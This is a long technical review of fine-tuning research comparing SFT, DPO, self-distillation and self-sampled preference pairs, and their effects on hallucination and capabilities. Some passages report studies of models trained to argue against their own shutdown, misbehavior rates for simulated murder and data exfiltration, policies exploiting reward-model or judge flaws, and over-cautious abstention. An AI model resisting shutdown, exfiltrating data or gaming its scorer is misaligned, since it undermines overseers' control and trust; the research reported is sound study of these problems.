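Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found that models can learn new facts with a much smaller drop in accuracy on facts they already know. They trained Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. In the main run, on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, ordinary SFT lowered accuracy on other known facts by about 15 points from its peak. With self-distillation, the drop was only about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts.

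Self-distillation first trains the model briefly on known facts and freezes a copy. It then adds a penalty to the usual loss, equal to the KL divergence between the copy's token probabilities and the current model's. DPO's loss has no such penalty, so the model's other probabilities can change more freely.

Kaplan and colleagues attribute the damage to interference between similar facts rather than to a habit of guessing. They taught the model about invented places in real countries, giving some city-like names such as "Bergadena" and others random codes. With a million such facts, the city-like names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the codes lowered it by at most 4. If answering unknown questions taught a general habit of guessing, the codes should have done as much harm as the names. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes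 a related finding, that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

This is good evidence about forgetting, but it doesn't test much of the guessing argument. The model had originally answered every test question correctly, so the experiment did not measure how it responded to questions it had never been able to answer. A model could also learn to guess about codes without changing how it answers questions about cities. Forgetting known facts and guessing at unknown ones are separate harms, and self-distillation has been shown to reduce only forgetting.

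### When the rejected answer is the honest one

Another explanation is that the problem comes from rejecting hedged answers rather than from the strength of the chosen ones. Kang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments support this, because the model had no expert's answers to copy. It received 2 points for a right answer and lost 3 for a wrong one. As questions became less familiar, the model guessed more often if it also lost 3 points for abstaining, and said "I don't know" more often if there was no penalty for abstaining.

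In many of the DPO pairs used to train Olmo 3 Instruct, a newer model, the preferred answer comes from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. If the guessing argument were right, this training should lead to more false claims. Becker and colleagues found the opposite in biographies. Refusals rose from 9 to 200 out of 500, and the supported share of claims rose from 30.7% to 45.7%. These figures imply that unsupported claims fell from about 10,500 to 6,200, while supported ones rose from 4,638 to 5,230. On a broader set of topics, the supported share fell from 77.9% to 76.6%.

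Perhaps Qwen3-32B's answers about obscure people include admissions of ignorance more often than the rejected answers from the 0.6B model. The pairs would then have rewarded hedging, even though the preferred answers came from the stronger model. Counting the admissions in the preferred and rejected answers would test this.

But rejected hedges cannot be the only cause, because Gekhman and colleagues' runs had no rejected answers, and hedging probably played little part in Lin and colleagues' biographies. An experiment could separate the two explanations by independently varying whether the model knows the facts in the chosen answers and whether the rejected answers hedge.

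Some developers already match preference pairs to the model's knowledge. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes earlier work that used DPO to train models to prefer admitting uncertainty over giving a wrong answer, and warns that such training can leave a model either too cautious or still too ready to answer. *Divide-Then-Align* (2025) builds similar pairs for models that use retrieved documents. It adds an SFT term because DPO alone mostly lowered the probability of the rejected answers.

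Other methods choose preferred answers only by whether they are true. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) adds true-or-false labels to preference pairs and swaps the preferred and rejected answers where necessary. This reduced hallucinations in seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, so correcting false preferences can help even without measuring what each model knows. *PretrainRL* (2026) proposes using DPO during pretraining to teach the model facts it gets wrong, by preferring true facts to the model's own wrong answers.

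For models that describe images, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) has GPT-4V correct the student model's answers with as few changes as possible. The student trains on the corrections with SFT before DPO. The paper argues that DPO can hardly learn from improbable preferred answers because their weight in the update approaches zero. But the weight cannot be near zero at the start of training, when it is one half for every pair.

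Current models also lose correct answers when they are too cautious. *FinCutBench* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on multiple-choice questions about recent financial events. When it had to choose an answer, it was right 53.8% of the time. When it could say "I don't know", it did so 96.4% of the time and was right on 98.4% of the rest, so it answered only 3.5% of all the questions correctly. Lucky guesses among four options explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

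## Alignment data written by another model

A student model can get worse at reasoning after training on answers that contain no unfamiliar facts, most likely because another model wrote them. The clearest early evidence comes from the LessWrong study that defined off-model SFT.

### Losses on hard mathematics

The LessWrong team trained student models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families on a teacher model's answers to Alpaca prompts, a public set of everyday requests. The teachers ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Most runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network. The team tested each student on 200 problems from each of four benchmarks.

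Scores on IFEval and MMLU mostly did not fall. Some students did much worse on MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems, depending on the pairing of student and teacher, and their scores dropped more on harder problems. An MMLU answer takes a single token, while hard mathematics takes a long chain of reasoning. Removing the few mathematics problems from the Alpaca data did not change the results, so the students had not learned bad mathematics from the teacher.

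### Four explanations

Imitation of a less capable teacher may explain some of the loss, but probably not all of it. Ordinary chat answers could reveal how capable their author is, and training on them could lower the student's performance to match. Llama teachers, which are poor at mathematics, did tend to do more damage. But Qwen students also got worse when the teacher was Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and a line fitted to all the pairings predicted a substantial loss even from a teacher as good as the student.

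Perplexity, which is calculated from the average log-probability per token, only weakly predicted how much the teacher's answers damaged the student. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that improbable text does damage by changing the student's parameters erratically. Lists of three-digit numbers written by the teacher had a higher perplexity than its chat answers but did much less harm.

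The team also considered whether training simply adds noise to the parameters. They trained students on an equal mix of their own answers, marked "mode A" in the system prompt, and the teacher's answers, marked "mode B". The students solved mathematics problems as well as before in mode A but worse in mode B, whereas noise should have harmed both. The exception was Llama-70B, which got worse in both modes when the team trained all its parameters. They suggest that it could not easily distinguish its own answers from those of its teacher, a smaller model from the same family.

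They favor the explanation that the student adopts the teacher's style of reasoning but reasons badly in it. Style here includes phrasing, layout, the order of steps and the habit of checking them. For example, Qwen models usually format mathematics with LaTeX and markdown, but stopped after training on Llama-8B's answers. Reinforcement learning had only taught them to reason in their own style.

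The best evidence that the student kept its mathematical ability is how easily the damage reverses. A small amount of SFT on chat answers the student had written before the damage usually restored most of its performance. Those answers were unrelated to the benchmarks, so they could not have retaught the mathematics. Starting a damaged Qwen model's solution with a passage written by the undamaged model also helped. The same passages helped Llama models much less, so they did not work just by supplying part of the solution.

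Two other experiments changed the training. Qwen3 models lost less when they were trained with their reasoning mode off and tested with it on, because the training did not involve their reasoning. The other experiment put examples of the teacher's answers in the prompt during training and removed them for the test, which was meant to teach the student to use the teacher's style only when the prompt called for it. This protected Qwen-235B and DeepSeek but did little for Llama-70B or Qwen-4B.

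The team considers these results compelling together, though each is weak alone. Many come from a single weak teacher, Llama-8B, so they provide less evidence about why Claude Opus 4.7's answers did harm. "Style" is also broad enough to include merely learning to write fewer steps, which would likewise hurt the student most on hard problems.

In a side experiment, the team had each model write answers in pirate speech under a system prompt, then trained it on those answers without the prompt. A model would almost never talk like a pirate unprompted, so the wording was out of its reach. Yet the training did little or no damage, except on IFEval, which penalizes some features of pirate speech. This suggests that training a model on wording it would not normally use can be harmless if the model wrote it itself.

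### Who rewrites the answer

In the LessWrong experiments, changing the teacher also changed what the answers said. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) kept the content roughly fixed in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They wanted to teach Qwen3.5-4B one of two traits, either concern for animal welfare or arguing against its own shutdown, which was an example of an unwanted behavior. GPT-4.1 wrote a first version of every answer. Then either GPT-4.1 or Qwen rewrote it to make the reasons behind the trait more explicit, and they trained Qwen on the rewritten answers.

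They measured the loss in performance on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The table includes a follow-up in which other models rewrote the same first versions.

| Who rewrote the answers | GPQA, animal welfare | GPQA, self-preservation |
|---|---|---|
| The student | 67.2% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 67.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1 or Sonnet 5 | 57.1–60.4% | 57.1–60.4% |

The last row gives one range for both models and both traits. The student scored about 73% to 74% before training, so even training on its own rewrites lowered its score by around five points. Training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 or Anthropic's Sonnet 5 lowered it by about three times as much.

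Qwen3.6-27B is several times the student's size, yet its rewrites did no more damage than the student's own. De la Fuente and Conmy conclude that the damage depends on how close the text is to the student's own writing rather than how capable its author is. Rewrites to which the student assigned lower probability did more harm. The LessWrong study found only a weak link with perplexity, but both results can be true. When several models rewrite the same answer, differences in probability mostly reflect style, while the difference between a list of numbers and a chat answer reflects many other things. De la Fuente and Conmy acknowledge that comparing four writers cannot separate the effect of closeness from the effects of other differences between them.

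GPT-4.1's rewrites did more damage, but they also produced the stronger trait in both cases. On a scale from 0 to 5, the student's concern for animals reached 2.03 with GPT-4.1's rewrites and 1.65 with Qwen3.6-27B's. GPT-4.1 may have stated the reasons more forcefully, in which case the two sets of rewrites did not have quite the same content.

The loss of capability also depended on the benchmark. In the animal-welfare experiment, MMLU scores did not clearly depend on which model had rewritten the answers. Training lowered MATH scores by similar amounts whichever model had written the data. The MATH result fits poorly with the explanation based on reasoning style, because the LessWrong team had found the damage in mathematics.

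### The teacher's reasoning in the student's style

If the teacher's style causes the harm, a student should be able to learn the teacher's reasoning once that style is removed. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on programming problems. The student was Qwen3-8B, which already writes out its reasoning, and the teacher was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI.

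Their method, TESSY, has the two models take turns writing each solution. The student begins with a phrase such as "Okay, let's see", and the teacher continues with the technical content. Each turn is at most 20 tokens, and a small classifier ends it early where the text switches between style and technical content. The student writes the final answer. The teacher supplied up to 78% of the tokens.

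| SFT data for Qwen3-8B | LiveCodeBench-V5 | LiveCodeBench-Pro | OJBench | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 25.4 | 18.8 | 69.2 |
| Best of the student's own five answers | 54.6 | 26.1 | 18.3 | 66.8 |
| Student's version of the teacher's answer | 51.5 | 19.3 | 14.2 | 62.3 |
| Student's reasoning, teacher's answer | 35.3 | 21.4 | 14.0 | 64.5 |
| Teacher's reasoning, student's answer | 47.9 | 24.4 | 12.5 | 69.1 |
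| Teacher only | 41.3 | 22.1 | 8.7 | 66.5 |
| TESSY | 62.9 | 36.7 | 25.4 | 70.1 |

The first three benchmarks test programming and the last tests mathematics. The teacher's own solutions more than halved the student's OJBench score, while the jointly written ones raised it by a third. So the teacher's wording hindered this student more than its reasoning did.

However, style may not explain the whole gain. With a limit of 40,000 tokens, the jointly written solutions scored 11 points higher on OJBench than the teacher alone, probably because their reasoning ended sooner. The teacher scored higher only when the limit was 64,000. Some of the student's improvement could therefore have come from solutions that were shorter and more often finished.

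Having the student write the text isn't enough either. In one condition, the student saw the teacher's answer before writing its own reasoning and solution, and training on the results lowered all four scores. A student that has been given the answer can skip the work of finding it, so its text may be a poor example of how to solve a problem. Huang and colleagues mention such shortcuts as a known weakness of the approach.

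TESSY's advantage over the teacher's unaltered solutions shrank as the teacher got closer to the student. It was 16.8 points with GPT-OSS-120B, 3.5 with DeepSeek-R1 and 1.1 with Qwen3-235B, which is from the student's own family. The student's starting point also mattered. The pretrained version of Qwen3-8B improved when trained on either kind of data, presumably because it had less of a reasoning style to lose, though it ended up well below the finished model. A larger student, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gained 1.7 points on OJBench from the teacher's unaltered solutions and 10.1 from TESSY.

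Training on another model's responses can weaken a model's other abilities even when both models come from the same family. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the pretrained Qwen3-14B on Qwen3-32B's correct solutions to mathematics problems. Qwen3-14B's average on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.7 to 49.8, but its average on four tests of conversation, common sense, instruction-following and factuality fell from 45.7 to 21.1. Reinforcement learning on the same problems raised the two averages to 53.8 and 53.2. In the paper's 2026 conference version, Huan, Li and colleagues attribute the difference to training on the model's own outputs, whether through reinforcement learning or SFT.

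Training settings may account for part of these losses. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* found that a smaller learning rate greatly reduces them, although none of the methods tested removed them completely. According to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, performance on other tasks can dip early in training and later recover, so some reported losses come from stopping too soon. Huang and colleagues trained for up to nine passes over the data, so stopping too soon probably doesn't explain the losses they found.

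### Repairing an alignment recipe

De la Fuente and Conmy next examined a training recipe meant to make a model safer. Other researchers had trained Qwen3-32B on answers by Claude Opus that view all kinds of questions through a philosophy of impermanence. They hoped this outlook would make the model less inclined to protect itself, but they had not reported how the training affected its general abilities.

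The table shows GPQA accuracy and a misbehavior rate, which averages how often the model commits murder and how often it exfiltrates data in simulated scenarios. "Ordinary answers" are 2,956 replies Qwen3-32B wrote to everyday requests unrelated to the philosophy. They make up 23% of the examples in the mixed data.

| SFT data for Qwen3-32B | GPQA | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 40–46% |
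| Claude's 9,963 philosophical answers | 48.0% | 2–3% |
| Philosophical answers by Qwen itself | 60.6% | 12.1% |
| Claude's, with Qwen's ordinary answers mixed in | 68.7% | 4.0% |
| Claude's first, Qwen's ordinary answers afterwards | 71.2% | 41.0% |
| Claude's, ignoring the 5% least probable tokens | 63.3% | 4.3% |

Training on Claude's answers nearly eliminated the model's misbehavior but lowered its GPQA score by 22 points. Mixing in Qwen's ordinary answers from the start recovered almost all of that loss and kept most of the safety gain. Adding them afterwards restored the model's abilities but erased the trait. That last result comes from a separate, older run, so the effect sizes are only roughly comparable, but the difference between 4% and 41% is too large for that to matter much. The order probably matters because later training on ordinary answers moves the model back towards its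 earlier behavior, with no philosophical examples left to maintain the trait.

Another control replaced Qwen's answers to everyday requests with Sonnet's answers to the same requests. GPQA accuracy was 38.9%, compared with 71.7% in the matching run with Qwen's answers, and misbehavior stayed near zero in both. The benefit therefore came from using answers Qwen had written, rather than from including everyday requests. This was a single run with one outside model, so answers from a model more similar to Qwen might have worked better.

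The last row of the table is the most direct evidence on improbable text. When de la Fuente and Conmy excluded from the loss the 5% of Claude's tokens that were least probable under Qwen, the model regained 15 of the 22 points, and misbehavior stayed low. These few tokens seem to have caused much of the drop without being needed for the trait. The gain was smaller, about six points, when they trained all of the model's parameters instead of using LoRA.

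Much of the lost accuracy came from questions the model never finished. In the run that trained all parameters on Claude's answers, the model gave a final answer to about 71% of questions, compared with 98% before training. Its reasoning also became less accurate. It was right on about 71% of the questions it finished, which is similar to the original model's accuracy, but those were the easier questions, and the original model did better on them. Allowing longer answers did not help.

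GPQA is almost the only measure of ability in these experiments. The mixed-in answers might protect the model's reasoning on everyday prompts but not on prompts that evoke the philosophy, and nobody tested this possibility.

### Why the student's own answers protect it

Training on the student's earlier answers works like a penalty for moving away from its starting point. If π₀ is the starting model and π the current one, the average SFT loss on answers sampled from π₀ is

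−E[log π(y|x)] = KL(π₀ ‖ π) + constant

where the constant does not depend on π. The KL divergence is zero at the start, so on average these answers exert no pull at first. The pull appears once other data has moved the model. If Sonnet writes the answers, Sonnet's distribution takes the place of π₀ in the formula. The divergence is then large from the beginning, and the extra data pulls the student further from its own style.

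*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) makes the same connection and finds that text a model generates without a prompt can replace real pretraining data for this purpose. Developers have started to use the idea. The training recipe in *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) combines new data with answers and reasoning from the unmodified model, and with some of that model's original training data.

The quality of the student's answers still matters. In *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on eight tasks in turn. By the end, its scores on the earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 13.9 points. Mixing in a few of the original correct answers, equal to 1% of the new data, cut the loss to 4.3 points. Replacing those with the student's own best-scoring answers cut it to 2.3 points, but using its low-scoring answers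 led to a greater loss than using the original correct ones. Chen and colleagues take this as proof that the benefit comes from the student having written the answers, and not from their quality alone, but it shows at least as clearly that the answers also have to be good.

### Another model's answers as the preferred side

All of this damage occurred under SFT. DPO could avoid it if the rejected answer shares the teacher's style, because the style then largely cancels out of the difference between the chosen and rejected answers. The Olmo 3 pairs fit this account. Qwen3-32B's answers harmed the student under SFT but helped it under DPO, where a smaller Qwen model wrote the rejected answers.

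The evidence on teaching a new manner of speaking is mostly informal. In a comment under the LessWrong study, a co-author wrote, without publishing scores, that DPO with another model's answers had not degraded the student's abilities, probably because of this canceling, but had also taught less than SFT. The team had tried to make Qwen3-30B-A3B talk like a pirate by preferring Llama-8B's pirate answers to its normal ones, but the student did not learn to do it. Longer training, a higher learning rate and the DPO-Positive loss did not solve the problem. Lowering β worked best, but the student still spoke like a pirate only some of the time and sometimes produced only a string of repeated symbols.

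The loss function makes both outcomes plausible. Suppose the log-probability of a pirate answer starts 200 below that of the normal answer. With β = 0.1, the pair reaches a margin of 5 once the gap has changed by 50. The pirate answer is then still 150 below the normal one, but the pair has almost stopped influencing training. With β = 0.01, the same margin requires a change of 500, which is more than enough to reverse the order. It is also enough to make the normal answer so improbable that the model mostly produces text found in neither answer.

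Another commenter also failed to teach Qwen3-30B-A3B pirate speech with DPO. They then added a sentence asking the model to play a fictional character to every prompt, in both training and testing. With that sentence, the larger Qwen3-235B talked like a pirate on about 60% of new prompts. The sentence makes pirate speech more likely even before training, so the model may already have been able to produce the preferred answers. The change of model could also explain the success.

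In a published study, *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) had more success with a similar approach. They taught three students of 4 to 8 billion parameters eleven personas, such as poetic, sarcastic or loving. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the chosen answers while playing the persona, and the rejected answers were the student's ordinary ones. To test the students, they had the original model answer a question and the trained one continue, then used a classifier to identify the persona from the continuation. After DPO alone, the classifier scored between 0.66 and 0.84 out of 1, depending on the student. Further SFT on text that the trained student had written about itself raised this to between 0.86 and 0.95.

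DPO may not be the only cause of the first stage's results. The loss also included an SFT term on the chosen answers with a weight of 0.1, while DPO's gradient on them starts with a weight of 0.05 when β is 0.1. Unless the SFT term was averaged over each answer's tokens, it was stronger than DPO's from the start. An SFT term could also cause the damage that DPO otherwise avoids.

Maiya and colleagues report little or no effect on general abilities. For the loving persona, Llama's MMLU score fell from 67.4 to 65.3, within the margin of error, though Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell from 54.7 to 47.4. None of their five benchmarks requires the model to write out its reasoning. The LessWrong students kept their MMLU scores even when they became much worse at hard mathematics, so these benchmarks would probably not have revealed the same damage in Maiya and colleagues' models.

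## Preference pairs sampled from the model itself

When the answers in a pair come from two different models, style alone can reveal which one is preferred, as *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* also found. Sampling both answers from the policy removes this cue, but the chosen answer can then be no better than the best one the policy wrote.

### The sampling loop

Each round of training has the same steps:

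1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Score them with a reward model or a judge.
3. Pair a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one, and drop prompts whose answers score too nearly alike.
4. Train on the pairs with DPO, using the policy from the start of the round as the reference model.
5. Repeat with fresh answers from the new policy.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*, for example, filters general helpfulness pairs by score and length. The best of four answers must score above 6 and beat the worst by at least 2 points, and the longer answer may have at most 1.5 times as many tokens as the shorter. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) notes that training on a model's own answers in this way is only partly online, because the answers arrive in batches.

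Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had the policy grade its own answers in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They first trained Llama 2 70B with SFT on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. In each round, the model wrote four answers per prompt and graded each one three times. Its win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 9.9% to 15.4% after one round of DPO and to 20.4% after two. It did not improve in mathematics or logical reasoning, which Yuan and colleagues take as a sign that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

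*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared training methods on small artificial problems and on full language models. Sampling from the current policy and lowering the probability of bad answers both helped most when the best answers were unlikely under the starting model. Both techniques quickly concentrate probability on a few good answers, whereas SFT trains the model toward all the good answers in its data at once. When the best answers were already likely, SFT could be enough. This suggests that a model should sample its own answers precisely when good ones are hard for it to reach, although later experiments suggest that some models are too weak for this to work.

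### Own and outside pairs over two rounds

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained five models for two rounds of DPO. Each round used either pairs of answers that the policy generated for each UltraFeedback prompt or pairs that other models had written for the UltraFeedback dataset. PairRM, a preference model with only 0.4 billion parameters, labeled both kinds. The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval scores.

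| Pairs used | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 (2.7B) | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| Outside | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Outside, then outside | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| Outside, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| Own, then outside | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
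| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

Llama gained 9.5 points from its own preference pairs and 3.1 from outside pairs. Zephyr gained 5.6 points from its own pairs and 12.7 from outside pairs, but its own pairs added another 12.5 when used after the outside pairs. Phi-2 got worse when it started with its own pairs. The results for Phi-2 and Pythia are less certain because the two sources always differ by less than two points for these models.

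The Llama model had already been through preference training at Meta, while the others had not, so past training may matter as much as ability. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, found the same pattern. A Mistral 7B model that is closely related to Zephyr and had only been through SFT learned more from pairs written by the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B than from its own, while two models that had already been through full post-training learned more from their own.

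Tajwar and colleagues' result is compatible with these findings. Repeated sampling can move a policy towards an unlikely answer if each round contains a slightly better response than the last, but not if the model's samples are all poor in the same way.

### A two-stage account and a test for switching

Sun and colleagues propose that alignment has two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the policy hasn't yet learned what good answers look like and needs diverse pairs. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, sampling from the policy can produce good answers, and the quality of the pairs matters more.

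One experiment separated the effect of diversity from that of authorship by training Zephyr on pairs in which Llama-3-8B had written both answers. GPT-4 Turbo preferred Llama's answers to UltraFeedback's chosen ones 59% of the time, but in the first round Llama's pairs added 5.4 points, while UltraFeedback's added 12.7. After a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round added 8.6 points with Llama's pairs and 3.0 with UltraFeedback's.

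Pairs whose chosen answers were better thus improved Zephyr less at first. Sun and colleagues credit UltraFeedback's diversity, which they measure by how much the log-probabilities of the two answers in a pair differ. Another possible explanation, based on delta learning, is that two samples from one model are often about equally good, whereas UltraFeedback pairs the best of four answers with a random one of the rest. The Mistral result supports this. In that experiment, one model, Qwen2.5-72B, also wrote both answers in each outside pair, but the team used the best and worst of five. UltraFeedback's second-round gain may also have been small partly because the model had apparently already been trained on the same pairs. When Zephyr was not trained on them until the second round, they added 8.5 points.

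Sun and colleagues also offer a test for when to switch to the policy's own pairs. For each of 2,000 prompts, PairRM compares two answers from the policy with two outside answers, making four comparisons. If the policy's answers win more than half of all comparisons, the developer should use own pairs. The test takes about 3% of the computation of one pass over the training data. Llama's answers won 62% at the start, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. After its outside round, Zephyr's share rose to 66%. (The formula printed with these scores gives the outside answers' share, but the paper's algorithm and conclusions only make sense the other way round.)

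Across the five models, with three starting points each, the test identified the better source in 14 of 15 cases. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own pairs. Its answers won 58% of the comparisons, yet outside pairs then helped more. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the comparisons with a correction for length, Zephyr's answers won only 46%. PairRM had labeled the pairs Zephyr had just trained on, so Zephyr may have learned to produce answers that PairRM scores highly without improving as much by other standards.

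The test in effect measures whose answers are better, not which pairs a model will learn more from. Llama's answers would almost certainly have beaten Zephyr's at the start, but training on Llama's pairs helped Zephyr no more than training on its own. The test also did not predict a collapse under another preference loss, SLiC-HF. Llama scored 28.9 after a round of training on outside pairs and won 66% of the comparisons, but fell to 12.7 after training on its own pairs.

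### Mathematics and European languages

Yan and colleagues varied the source of the chosen and rejected answers separately, using problems from MATH. To get the policy's own answers, they had it write eight solutions to each problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and worst with the correct solution for reference. The outside answers were the dataset's solution as the chosen answer and one from Qwen1.5-7B as the rejected answer. The table shows how often GPT-4 gave full marks to the trained model's solutions on two mathematics tests.

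| Chosen | Rejected | Baichuan2-13B | Baichuan2-33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Own | Own | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Outside | Own | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Own | Outside | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Outside | Outside | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Both models did best when trained on pairs of their own answers. For the 13B model, the source of the rejected answer mattered more than the source of the chosen one, and training on rejected answers from other sources left it worse than when it started. This fits the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of an already improbable answer does the most damage. Developers often build mathematics pairs by matching the dataset's correct solutions with the model's own errors, but such pairs hardly helped either model.

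At 33B, training on pairs made entirely of outside answers came within a point of training on pairs of the model's own answers. The squeezing effect does not explain why the gap was so small. The comparison also favors the model's own pairs, because GPT-4 had compared those answers and the team had dropped problems where all eight answers were equally good or bad.

In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) tested self-sampled pairs in seven European languages. The policy wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and a reward model trained on English preferences scored them. After training on all the languages together, EuroLLM-9B's scores on a set of language benchmarks changed by between −1.3 and +1.2 points, with an average gain of about 0.4. The average gain was about 0.2 with pairs written by aya-3B, although aya-3B's pairs helped more in Danish.

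Zhang and colleagues conclude that the results depend on whether the policy wrote the data, not on the data's quality. But aya-3B is a smaller model with lower scores in every language, so its answers were probably worse, besides coming from a different model. The differences are also small, and the experiment doesn't show what effect pairs from a stronger model would have.

The gains were clearer in open-ended answers. One judge preferred the trained EuroLLM to the original in 54% to 58% of comparisons, depending on the language, and a second judge in 51% to 57%. SFT on only aya-3B's own highest-scoring answers lowered its benchmark scores in every language, by 3.0 to 10.6 points. Training a model on its own writing can therefore harm it, although the SFT runs used a learning rate forty times as high as the DPO runs.

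### When good answers are rare

If a fraction p of the policy's answers to a prompt are good, the chance that n samples include at least one good one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of good answers | 8 samples | 64 samples | 200 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 6% | 18% |

In reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong scores, a model learns nothing from a prompt if none of its sampled answers is correct. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer's score with the average for the same prompt. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) points out that if every answer fails, all the scores equal the average, so the prompt contributes exactly zero to the gradient. Discarding such prompts saves computation but doesn't give the model a correct answer to learn from.

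DPO with a graded judge can still form a pair from two bad answers. By the logic of delta learning, such a pair may be useful if one answer really is better, but often the difference in scores will be the judge's mistake. Suppose a scorer accepts every good answer and 5% of the bad ones. If 1% of answers are good, then out of 1,000 samples it accepts 10 good answers and about 50 bad ones, so one accepted answer in six is good. If 20% are good, it accepts 200 good answers and 40 bad ones, so five in six are good. Drawing more samples raises the chance of finding a good answer but doesn't change these proportions.

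Further rounds can compound the mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes how a judge that stops improving limits self-rewarding training and leads the policy to exploit the judge's flaws. One remedy is to train the model to evaluate its own grading too. Zhang and colleagues also tried scoring new answers throughout training, but only in Danish. EuroLLM's score stayed within 0.2 points of its starting value, while training on pairs built in advance raised it by about 0.6. They suspect that constant feedback amplified the reward model's biases, but this run also used 16 samples per prompt instead of 64.

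A few outside answers may be enough to get a policy past this limit. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) simulated problems that require a short series of decisions. GRPO reached 99.1% accuracy on easy problems but stayed at 0.0% on problems with four decisions for which the starting policy had no preference for the correct choice. The paper's method also samples answers guided by an outside explanation, and trains on them only if they are correct and better than the unguided ones. Accuracy on the hard problems rose to 99.5%, although the method accepted an average of only 7.4 guided answers per run. The same hard decisions recurred across problems, so what the policy learned from one problem helped it solve others, but real tasks may have fewer decisions in common.

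### Which samples to pair

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found that the obvious way to choose a pair, preferring the best sample to the worst, fails as the number of samples grows. They trained two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, one with only SFT and one with full post-training ("Instruct"). Going from 5 to 200 samples per prompt brought no steady improvement, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct got worse.

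They then sorted each prompt's 200 answers by reward and picked seven: the best, the worst, and the five closest to µ, µ ± σ and µ ± 2σ, where µ is the mean reward and σ is the standard deviation. They trained on each of the 21 pairings and found that the rejected answer was the problem. The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval scores for the pairings that used the best answer as the chosen one.

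| Rejected answer | Llama, SFT only | Llama Instruct | Mistral, SFT only | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 16.8 | 43.1 | 15.9 | 33.5 |
| µ − 2σ | 19.1 | 48.1 | 19.6 | 34.2 |
| µ − σ | 18.6 | 47.8 | 17.3 | 31.7 |
| µ | 17.8 | 47.7 | 17.3 | 28.9 |
| µ + σ | 17.6 | 38.1 | 16.1 | 23.3 |
| µ + 2σ | 10.6 | 25.9 | 8.0 | 19.8 |

Rejecting an answer two standard deviations below the mean reward worked best for all four models. If rewards follow a normal curve, four or five answers out of 200 score lower than that. Preferring the best answer to the worst gave the lowest training loss but did not work as well, so Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting. The worst of 200 answers may also be a failure that the policy would hardly ever repeat, so making it rarer would help little. When both answers were very good, they were too similar for the model to learn much.

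Their practical recipe uses the highest-scoring of all the samples as the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring of five random answers as the rejected one. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for µ − 2σ, but if scores are normally distributed, it averages only 1.2σ below the mean. This difference should matter little for the Llama models, which scored almost as well with rejected answers at µ − σ as at µ − 2σ.

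With 400 samples, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 49.1 using the recipe and 42.0 when trained to prefer the best of the 400 to the worst. Another team had reported 48.2 using the best and worst of only five samples, so the recipe scored about one point higher with eighty times as many samples.

### Continuing a stronger model's opening

In InCo-DPO, a stronger model writes the first two to eight tokens of an answer and the policy writes the rest. Wang and colleagues generated five such answers per prompt, with openings from Qwen2.5-72B, and used a reward model to pick the best and worst. They also had the policy rewrite Qwen's complete answers in its own words.

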